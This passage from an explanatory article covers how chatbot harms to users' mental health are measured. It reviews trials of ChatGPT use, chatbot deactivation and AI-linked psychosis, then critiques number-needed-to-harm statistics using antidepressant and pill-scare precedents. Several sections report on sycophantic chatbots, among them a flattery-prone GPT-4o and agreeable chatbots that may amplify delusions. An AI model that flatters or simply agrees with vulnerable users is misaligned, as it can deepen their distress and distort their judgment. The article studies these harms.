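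The trial also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. This was a responsible precaution, but the results apply to a filtered GPT-4o, used once by a general sample of adults. Because the hobby group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether fewer than 6–8% of participants would have deteriorated without using a chatbot.

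### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), says that the trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) completed it. If people who felt worse were more likely to quit, the results for those who finished would look too good.

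The four outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who spoke to the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed. The standard error in the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.07 points. Even if this estimate is right, the effect is tiny, about a twentieth of the usual spread between people.

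It may not be right. The degrees of freedom show that the regression treated about 4,900 weekly measurements as if each came from a different person, when they came from 981 people. Five answers from one person contain less information than answers from five people, so the interval is too narrow. Another analysis in the appendix accounts for repeated answers and estimates the difference at 0.02 points, with an interval from roughly 0.06 points less lonely to 0.02 points lonelier. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that voice and text affect loneliness differently.

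Loneliness fell slightly across all nine groups over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season might explain the fall. This is a serious possibility, because in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an app designed to improve well-being, loneliness also fell in the comparison group over the semester. It fell faster among people with the app, and only that extra fall is evidence that the app helped.

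The trial's most alarming result is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. Randomization doesn't establish that the extra time made them lonelier, because the researchers assigned people to voices and subjects but let them decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might have both talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier because of the breakup.

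### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Two other trials changed the chatbot's personality. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make its replies invite a relationship more or less strongly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. The versions that invited a relationship more strongly had no clear effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people), with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

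They did find a difference in what they call signs of dependency, where a person grew sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. Each person either showed this pattern or didn't, so the result can be expressed as an absolute risk difference. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 and NNH of 23 correspond to about 25% of people with the warmer versions and 21% with the colder ones, a difference of about 4 points. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 9 points. Of the results from these trials, this is the most similar to the table for the migraine pill, although "wanting" a chatbot more and liking it less is far from a diagnosis.

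Kirk and colleagues also show how much the choice of comparison group can change a conclusion. They randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI about emotional matters and others to talk to it about politics. After a month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11), which looks like harm. But the researchers had also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once that month. Compared with them, the emotional group was no worse off (0.01 standard deviations better, interval −0.04 to 0.07), and the political group was better off. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the monthlong or single-conversation study, so this comparison is weaker. If it is right, the month of emotional conversations did no damage, and the two groups may have differed because the political conversations improved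 emotional health.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. With about 340 people in each group, the interval around this 0.19-point gap runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.33. People with the flattering chatbot didn't spend less time with others, and their mood was no worse. Both groups used a chatbot, so the gap measures the effect of flattery, and it would be a mistake to report it as the effect of using a chatbot.

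### Paying people to stop

People who have never used a chatbot are becoming scarce and unusual, so the most direct way to study "no use" is now to take chatbots away from people who use them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users from May to July 2026. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company.

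Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. That group also saw more people in person, and some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Their emotional state didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

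These are average scores, so they don't give a risk difference directly, but we can estimate one. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a bell curve and that 20% of users score above some threshold. Lowering every score by 0.10 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 17%. A difference of nearly 3 percentage points would be important for a product with hundreds of millions of users, even though few of them would notice such a small change in their own loneliness.

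There are several reasons to be cautious about the estimate:

- Only 74% of the one-day group completed the last survey of the experiment, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the one-day participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would exaggerate the benefit of stopping.
- Everyone knew which group they were in. There is no dummy chatbot to match the dummy pill, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.
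- People in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the others could earn less than $6.
- The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users.
- They planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3. When a study this size finds an effect of 0.1 that just passes the test for significance, the true effect is often smaller.

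If hours of chatbot use made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. The test is rough because participants estimated their own hours, but the result makes it more plausible that lonely people in the earlier OpenAI–MIT trial were choosing to talk for longer.

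Some people in the 14-day group asked friends instead of AI, and others presumably searched the web or managed without help. None of these trials assigned anybody specifically to web search. Researchers could do so fairly easily, for instance by asking people to assess the same medical problem and recording whether they decide to see a doctor. They would have to block the AI-written summaries that now appear above many search results, or the comparison group would also be using AI.

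### When distress comes first

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to use a chatbot to find out whether it makes them psychotic, so most of the evidence on severe harms comes from observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without controlling it. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is unclear which leads to which.

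A hypothetical population of 100,000 adults shows how strong the illusion can be. In this population, 10% of adults are depressed, and 40% of the depressed adults talk to a chatbot about their lives, compared with 20% of everyone else. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood.

| | Talk to a chatbot about their lives | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Not depressed | 18,000 | 72,000 |
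| Total | 22,000 | 78,000 |
| Share depressed | 18.2% | 7.7% |

A survey of this population would find that chatbot users are 2.4 times as likely to be depressed, with an absolute risk difference of 10.5 points. Because the survey is large, the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, at 9.9 to 11.0 points, but far from the true effect of zero. The interval accounts only for chance, so adding participants would not remove the confounding.

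Following people over time helps somewhat, because it shows the order of at least some events. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, more than once. They found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. But a person who moves to a new city may lose touch with friends, start talking to a chatbot and become unhappy, all because of the move.

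Bergson and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest recent study of psychosis, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They searched health records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

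*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the 28 cases came from 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. That is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. Dolan's article on the study, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (October 2026), reports that chatbots were associated with worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Like the Danish percentage, 0.013% is a share of all patients, so it is neither a risk among chatbot users nor a risk difference.

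The 38 Danish cases came from nearly 54,000 patients, according to PsyPost, so the share was about 0.07%, five times Vanderbilt's. The gap probably has more to do with how cases were found and counted than with differences between the patients. The Danish researchers counted several kinds of harm, while the Americans counted only psychosis, and psychiatrists may ask about chatbots more often in one place than the other. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Neuroscience News that the cases were only "the tip of the iceberg", but that the study doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

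The Vanderbilt study's main finding is that 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. The difference is 32 points, but the confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 57 points, because each group has only 28 people. These figures describe who the cases were, and researchers would also need to know how many first-episode patients used chatbots without getting worse to learn whether a first episode makes chatbots more dangerous. Age could also explain some of the gap, since first episodes usually come in the late teens or twenties, when people tend to use chatbots more.

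Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, offers an explanation in Psychiatric News. As psychosis develops, people have strange experiences that they need to make sense of, so "they are hungry for answers". She means that this makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, which is plausible. But it could also lead someone who is becoming psychotic for other reasons to start spending hours with ChatGPT. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of cases and had rarely set off new ones, but nobody knows how those patients would have fared without it.

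Of the 28 patients, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. The timing suggests the model may have contributed, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to read about AI psychosis and ask about it. Both of those changes would also raise the number of recorded cases.

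### How many people a trial would need

A large enough randomized trial would avoid these problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, with the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. The difference between the two risks is squared in the denominator, so detecting a difference a tenth as large takes far more people, and rare harms tend to involve small differences:

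| Baseline risk | Risk with the exposure | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 200 per 10,000 | 300 per 10,000 (the migraine pill) | 3,800 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 20 per 10,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 11 per 10,000 | 1.65 million |

The number in the last row rises to nearly 1.7 million with a small correction that some statisticians add. That row describes a chatbot that increases a serious harm by a tenth, from 10 people in 10,000 to 11. If 100 million people used it, that would be 10,000 extra cases.

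No academic trial can recruit close to 3.3 million participants. The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028. OpenAI and MIT paid people $100 each to complete their study, and at that rate the larger trial would cost $330 million in payments alone. University researchers can study loneliness, mood and dependency, and use a surrogate such as a questionnaire score for rarer harms.

A chatbot company could run a trial with 3.3 million participants, who would be about 0.4% of the more than 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026. Technology companies routinely show different versions of a product to random groups of users to see which one people prefer. OpenAI could have given the October update to a random half of its users first and counted the people in each half who later showed signs of a crisis. This would have produced the user-level risk difference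 that its post lacks, at least for harms that are visible in conversations.

Classifier errors would make a larger trial necessary. With the invented classifier from the previous section, a rise in the true risk from 10 to 11 per 10,000 would raise the flagged share only from about 13.0 to 13.8 per 10,000, so each group would need 3.3 million people instead of 1.65 million. OpenAI could still run a trial of that size. It would be a worse problem if the classifier made different mistakes with each version of the chatbot. Phang and colleagues warn that a model's personality can affect their classifiers' results, because many of the classifiers grade what the model writes. A warmer model might then appear to have more troubled users because it uses more affectionate language.

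Randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot also can't replace a comparison group that doesn't use chatbots. A company could pay some users to stay away, as in the deactivation study, but it could no longer observe them through its chatbot, so it would have to follow them with surveys or, with their permission, through health records.

Users would also have to agree to take part. Phang and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, argue that a company should inform users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them opt in. A trial of 3.3 million people would need about one weekly user in 270 to accept. The volunteers might be calmer or more trusting than other users, which would make the result less applicable to users in general. This difference wouldn't bias the comparison between the groups, as long as the company randomly assigned the volunteers after they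 agreed.

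## Number needed to harm: how it is calculated and where it fails

The number needed to harm (NNH) is derived from a measure of benefit, the number needed to treat (NNT). *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* (Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts, 1988) proposed the NNT, which is 1 divided by the amount by which a treatment lowers the absolute risk of a bad outcome. It is the number of patients a doctor has to treat, on average, to prevent one bad outcome. If the treatment raises the risk instead, dividing 1 by the increase gives the NNH.

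The NNT gives the same information as the risk difference, but not the same information as the relative risk reduction. *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995) uses the example of drugs for high blood pressure. In patients with moderately high blood pressure, the drugs lower the risk of a stroke within five years from about 20% on placebo to 12%. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the NNT is about 13. In patients with mildly high blood pressure, the drugs lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.9%, a difference of 0.6 points, and the NNT is 167. The relative reduction is 40% in both groups, so a doctor who knew only that figure might treat both equally aggressively. The risk differences show the contrast between the groups as well as the NNTs do, but Cook and Sackett prefer the NNT because they think doctors find numbers of patients more intuitive than probabilities.

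They also offer a shortcut for patients who differ from those in the trial. If the relative risk is the same for everybody, a patient with half the baseline risk has twice the NNT. The version for harms is:

NNH = 1 / [baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)]

For the migraine pill, the NNH is 1 / (0.02 × 0.5), or 100. Among people with a 1% baseline risk of fainting, it would be 200.

### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people

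Antidepressants are probably the closest medical precedent for the worry about chatbots and suicide. People start taking them when they are already distressed, so a suicidal thought in the second week could come from the drug or from the depression.

In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The trials lasted up to four months, and no participants died by suicide. According to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The NNH was therefore 50. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1 to 3 percentage points, which corresponds to an NNH between 33 and 100.

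The trials weren't designed to measure suicidal thinking, so somebody had to decide which recorded events counted. *Duty to Warn*, a commentary that defends the FDA's decision, describes how experts at Columbia University classified the reports with a standard coding scheme, without knowing who had taken the drug. Their work provided the kind of case definition a chatbot company needs for its logs.

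Bridge and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, pooled 27 trials and looked at benefits as well. For each condition, they estimated how many more young people responded to the drug than to placebo, and how many more reported suicidal thoughts or attempts. Per 1,000 people treated, their results are:

| Condition | Extra people who responded | NNT | Extra people with suicidal thoughts or attempts (95% interval) | NNH |
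|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 110 | 10 | 9 (−1 to 19) | 112 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 198 | 6 | 5 (−12 to 22) | 200 |
| Other anxiety disorders | 371 | 3 | 7 (−4 to 18) | 143 |
| All three together | | | 7 (1 to 13) | 143 |

(The NNTs are rounded up. The NNH for depression is the one in Scientific American's *Benefits of Antidepressants Outweigh Risk of Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*, and the NNH for obsessive-compulsive disorder and the one for other anxiety disorders follow from the differences.)

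The NNT of 10 is for depression, and the matching NNH is 112. The NNH of 143 covers harm across all three conditions, so it isn't directly comparable with that NNT.

Bridge and colleagues' NNH of 143 looks far more reassuring than the FDA's 50, although the underlying percentages are close. Scientific American gives them as 3% against 2% for Bridge and colleagues, and 4% against 2% for the FDA. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because the interval around the 143 runs from 77 to 1,000 and overlaps with the FDA's.

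With both numbers, a family can weigh the benefit against the harm. If 1,000 depressed young people take an antidepressant instead of a placebo, about 110 more will respond, and about nine more will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The benefit outweighs the harm unless the family considers one such episode more than about 12 times as bad as going without a response. Bridge and colleagues concluded that the benefits appear to be much greater than the risks, though they vary with age, condition and how long the patient has been ill.

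### Did the warning do harm?

After its analysis, the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning protected young people or scared them away from treatment.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 that met its design standards. The FDA had wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but the only study that measured this found no evidence that they did. Several studies found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose.

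In *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026) attribute 2,365 extra deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults to the FDA's boxed warning, and want the agency to remove it. The total matches an estimate of "almost 6,000" deaths between 2005 and 2010, explained in an article reposted by RiverBender. According to that article, youth suicides had fallen steadily for 13 years before the FDA's first warnings and then began to rise. The estimate seems to assume that the decline would have continued without the warnings, which nobody can check.

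Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), three former FDA scientists, two of whom contributed research to the original decision, reject this argument in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*. They point out that prescriptions to young people had returned to their old level by about 2011 and kept growing, while suicides among girls rose sharply. Also, only about 30% of people who die by suicide had contact with mental health services in the year before, so a change in prescribing could affect only a minority of them.

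Their most striking evidence is that youth suicides fell while prescriptions were falling. Between 2004 and 2007, the suicide rate dropped by 46% among girls aged 10–14 and by 30% among girls aged 15–19. But the rate for girls was unusually high in 2004. Measured from 2003, the declines in the same authors' table are only about 5% and 8%. Among boys, the rate fell by about 5% at ages 15–19 and by 30% at ages 10–14, the only large decline. These figures still don't fit the claim that the warning quickly caused more suicides, but they are much less dramatic.

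Both sides cite the same European data. European labels say that doctors should not use most of these drugs in under-18s, and youth suicide there has generally been stable or falling. Stone and colleagues take this as evidence that a stricter warning doesn't raise suicide rates. Khan and coauthors, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, argue that the European warning isn't boxed, so Europe's record supports moving the American warning out of its box. They also concede that it is "methodologically difficult" to establish that the warning caused the American deaths. The evidence that young people received less care is stronger than the evidence that thousands of them died as a result.

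Regulators have continued to add warnings despite the dispute. In October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new safety information for antidepressants, and *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reported that pharmacies might hand out a card about the risk. That month, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concluded that the drugs don't increase completed suicide in younger people. This conclusion and the FDA's NNH of 50 can both be correct, because the FDA counted suicidal thoughts and behavior, not deaths.

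Publishing an NNH for a chatbot might also lead some users to talk to a friend or a therapist instead, and others to talk to nobody.

### One product can have many NNHs

The FDA later also analyzed 372 trials with 99,231 adults, as Stone and colleagues describe. People under 25 had 2.3 times the odds of a suicide attempt if they took an antidepressant. Between 25 and 64 the drugs made no clear difference, and from 65 they were protective. For the same drugs and the same kind of outcome, a 20-year-old therefore has an NNH and a 70-year-old has an NNT, so a single average for all adults would mislead both.

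The NNH depends on the baseline risk, even if a product multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount. Suppose a chatbot raised the yearly risk of self-harm by a fifth in all its users. For those with a baseline risk of 0.5%, the NNH would be 1,000. For teenagers who had harmed themselves before and had a baseline risk of 10%, it would be 50. If most users were healthy adults, the company could publish an NNH close to 1,000, which would lead a parent of one of those teenagers to underestimate the chatbot's risk to their child.

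An NNH also needs a time period, and the NNH for one period doesn't determine the NNH for another. The migraine pill had an NNH of 100 over six months. If all the extra faints happened in the first two weeks, while patients adjusted to the drug, the NNH over a year would still be 100. If the extra risk continued at the same rate, it would be about 50.

Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, found that medical researchers often get this number (NNT) wrong. One analysis of tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, reported that doctors had to treat 16 patients "over one year" to prevent one flare-up, but it had pooled trials that lasted from three months to four years. The NNT was 72 in the three-month trials, 15 in the one-year trials, and 250 in the four-year trials. The four-year figure may be so high because most patients eventually have a flare-up, with or without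 the drug.

People who leave a study early can also distort the NNH. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app, and 10 develop insomnia in the first month. Another 490 then delete the app and leave the study. Of the 500 who remain, five develop insomnia in the second month. Dividing all 15 cases by the original 1,000 people gives a risk of 1.5%, but this assumes that none of the 490 who left developed insomnia in the second month. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, calculates the chance of avoiding insomnia in each period among those still in the study, then multiplies these chances together. Here the chance is 99% in each month, so the two-month risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. If the baseline risk is 1%, the correction lowers the NNH from 200 to about 100.

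Suissa cites a survey of four leading medical journals in which 60% of the studies with varying follow-up had calculated the NNT incorrectly. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who leave a trial have the same risk as those who stay, which may not have been true in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT.

### Intervals that run through infinity

Suppose a trial finds that a chatbot makes an extra 0.5% of people worse, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The NNH is 200. To get its confidence interval, researchers normally divide 1 by each end of the interval for the difference, which here gives −200 and 67. But a range from −200 to 67 leaves out the estimate of 200 and includes impossible values such as zero people.

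The statistician Douglas Altman explained what has gone wrong. As the difference shrinks towards zero, the NNH grows without limit, and on the other side of zero it becomes an NNT:

| True difference in risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| +1.5 points | One extra person harmed for every 67 |
| +0.5 points (the estimate) | One extra person harmed for every 200 |
| +0.1 points | One extra person harmed for every 1,000 |
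| 0 | No effect, so the NNH is infinite |
| −0.1 points | One extra person helped for every 1,000 |
| −0.5 points | One extra person helped for every 200 |

Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, suggests writing such a result as "NNTH 200 (NNTB 200 to ∞ to NNTH 67)", where H stands for harm and B for benefit. This notation is correct, but most readers would need the table to understand it. The risk difference with its confidence interval gives the same information more simply.

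Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out the interval or part of it. Altman found a comparison of two anti-nausea drugs in which the researchers had stopped the interval at infinity, which hid the possibility that the drug that looked worse was better, by as much as one patient in nine. For antidepressants, the NNH of 112 for depression comes from a difference of 0.9 percentage points with an interval from −0.1 to 1.9, so the data are consistent with anything from one young person harmed for every 53 treated to one helped for every 1,000.

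The NNH can be even more misleading when a trial finds no difference between groups. If exactly the same share of the advice and hobby groups had got worse in the AI Security Institute's trial, the margin of error would still have allowed an NNH as low as 29. But the calculated NNH would have been infinite, which readers could mistake for proof of safety.

### What counts as one harm

The NNH gives every event the same weight. The FDA's outcome included both passing thoughts of suicide and suicide attempts, and a person with either counted once. Suissa warns that anyone comparing an NNT with an NNH must make sure the outcomes are similarly important. For example, in patients with a history of heart disease or stroke, low-dose aspirin prevents one death for every 67 people treated and causes one non-fatal bleed in the gut for every 100. The two numbers are close, but most people would accept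 several such bleeds to avoid a death.

Chatbot research already has at least one NNH. Kirk and colleagues reported an NNH of 23 for signs of dependency on chatbots that invite a relationship. The NNH of 143 for antidepressants is for suicidal thoughts or attempts, which is a different harm, so the two numbers don't show that these chatbots are six times as dangerous as antidepressants.

Most chatbot trials report average scores, but calculating an NNH requires an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have. Researchers can create one by choosing a cut-off, but the NNH then depends on that choice. For example, the difference in loneliness in the deactivation study was 0.10 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve again, the NNH of continuing to use AI is about 25 if half of users count as lonely, 37 if a fifth do, and 105 if only the loneliest 5% do. A company could choose any of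 these cut-offs after seeing the data.

### When nobody prescribes the exposure

Calculating an NNH for using a chatbot at all, rather than for using a warmer one, requires the risk among similar people who don't use one, which OpenAI's figures don't include. Dividing 1 by the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania gives an NNH of about 1,400 for ChatGPT only if none of them would have shown those signs without it. If 0.06% of similar people showed such signs without ChatGPT, the NNH would be 10,000. If 0.08% did, ChatGPT would be helping one person in 10,000.

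When randomized trials are impossible, researchers have to use observational data to estimate the risk that a trial would have measured, and confounding becomes a problem again. In 2002 the statisticians Ralf Bender and Maria Blettner proposed a version of the NNH called the *number needed to be exposed*, which is calculated from a regression that adjusts for other differences between exposed and unexposed people. Around the same time, the epidemiologist Richard Heller and colleagues proposed several "impact numbers", which describe the burden on a whole population.

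An invented town of 10,000 adults shows how they differ. Of the 2,000 lonely adults, half use a companion app, and so do 1,000 of the other 8,000. Over a year, these shares become depressed:

| | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely adults | 22% of 1,000 | 20% of 1,000 |
| Other adults | 6% of 1,000 | 5% of 7,000 |
| Everyone | 14% of 2,000 | 6.9% of 8,000 |

The bottom row suggests an NNH of 14. But half of the app's users are lonely, compared with an eighth of the non-users, and lonely people become depressed more often anyway. If loneliness is the only relevant difference, the app adds 2 points to the risk of a lonely adult and 1 point to anyone else's. It therefore causes 30 cases among its 2,000 users, 20 of them in lonely people. The answer now depends on whom the question is about:

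| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If non-users started using the app, how many would it take to cause one extra case? | Number needed to be exposed | 89 |
| Among how many current users does the app cause one case? | Exposure impact number | 67 |
| Among how many people in the whole town does it cause one case? | Population impact number | 333 |
| Among how many cases of depression is one due to the app? | Case impact number | 28 |

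The number needed to be exposed is higher than the exposure impact number because the non-users are less lonely, so the app would harm them less on average. A mayor deciding how much to spend on the problem might care most about the 333 or the 28. Any unrecorded difference between users and non-users could make all four measures wrong.

### A billion users

An NNH is the same whether a product has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose that using a chatbot for a year raises the risk of some severe harm by 1 in 100,000. The NNH would be 100,000, and a drug label would call the reaction "very rare". Most people would reasonably ignore a risk that small when deciding whether to use the chatbot. With a billion users, the same risk would mean 10,000 extra cases a year.

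Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A person who decides not to use the chatbot lowers their own risk by only 1 in 100,000, while an engineer who removes a tenth of the excess risk prevents 1,000 cases a year. If a company published only the NNH, the engineer's work would look hardly worth doing. A newspaper that published only the total of 10,000 cases a year could frighten people whose own risk is small.

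The risk may also be spread very unevenly. If all 10,000 cases occurred among the most vulnerable 1% of users, the NNH would be 1,000 for those 10 million people and infinite for everyone else. It would then make sense to look for ways to protect that group, but readers couldn't tell from the overall NNH that it exists.

The excess risk is also a net figure. A chatbot might push 30 users in every million into a crisis and keep 20 others out of one. The net effect would again be 10 per million, or an NNH of 100,000. Among a billion users, the chatbot would have harmed 30,000 people and protected 20,000. A company that knew this could try to prevent the 30,000 cases without losing the benefit to the others, whereas withdrawing the chatbot would reduce the total number of crises by only 10,000.

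An ordinary trial would provide very little information about an excess this small. If the baseline risk were 10 in 100,000 and a trial with 100,000 people per group measured the true difference exactly, the 95% confidence interval, scaled to a billion users, would still run from about 80,000 fewer cases a year to 100,000 more.

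## Whether readers understand these numbers better

The case for clinical harm metrics depends on readers understanding an absolute risk difference or an NNH better than the figures they would otherwise see. Researchers have tested this many times with drugs and screening tests. They typically show people the same result in different formats, then ask what it means, how large the effect seems and whether they would accept the treatment.

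### Relative reductions, absolute reductions and NNTs

In Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of health professionals and the public. The table shows how far apart relative reductions, absolute reductions and NNTs were, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Comparison | Understanding | How large the effect seemed | Persuasiveness |
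|---|---|---|---|
| Relative minus absolute | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative minus NNT | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute minus NNT | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

Relative reductions seemed larger than absolute ones and persuaded more people. There was no sign that people understood absolute reductions better, but the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either format. Akl and colleagues' main argument against reporting relative figures alone is logical rather than experimental. Without absolute figures, readers can't weigh benefits against harms. For example, a drug that lowers one risk from 10% to 5% and raises another from 0.1% to 0.2% may be worth taking, although it sounds like a poor choice when described as halving one risk and doubling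 another.

Readers understood NNTs least well. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations means the average person who saw a relative reduction understood it better than about 77% of those who saw an NNT. Cook and Sackett had recommended NNTs because they thought doctors would find them intuitive, but Cochrane found no overall differences between health professionals and the public.

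Later reviews are more favourable to absolute figures, but not to NNTs. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a review of 91 studies, concluded that people answered more accurately with absolute reductions than with relative ones, and that NNTs reduced understanding. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) rated most of the evidence on understanding as weak or insufficient. Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers ask different questions. In one study in the 2025 review, people were best at picking the more effective treatment when they saw relative reductions, which only required them to notice that 50% is more than 25%. In two others, people had to calculate how far a risk had fallen, and they did better when they saw the percentages before and after treatment.

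The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In the companion review, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), relative reductions made people more willing to act in 14 of 17 findings. In six of seven findings, NNTs made people less willing to act than most other formats did.

A Norwegian study of 1,754 people seems to contradict this. I.M. Matters' *One intervention, many ways to explain risks* (2008) reports that patients were most likely to accept a heart drug when told it prevented a heart attack in one of every 13 patients. But the other explanations described how long the drug would delay a heart attack, so the study doesn't show that NNTs are more persuasive than percentages.

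Some evidence also suggests that readers pay little attention to the size of an NNT. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes research in which 80% of participants agreed that a medication was beneficial, whatever its NNT, and it advises against using NNTs with the public. The Incidental Economist's *Do NNTs work?* defends NNTs, mainly because they show how seldom some treatments help, but accepts that people can find them hard to understand.

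The Cochrane comparisons were all about benefits, so they are only indirect evidence about the NNH. But a larger NNH, like a larger NNT, means a smaller effect, so a reader in a hurry could easily think that a chatbot with an NNH of 1,000 is more dangerous than one with an NNH of 50.

### The pill scare of 1995

The standard example used to argue for reporting absolute risks is a British drug warning. In October 1995, the Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis (blood clots). *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) explains that about 1 in 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills had a thrombosis, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the new ones. Many women were frightened and stopped taking the pill. By one estimate, there were 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, which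 cost the National Health Service about £4–6 million.

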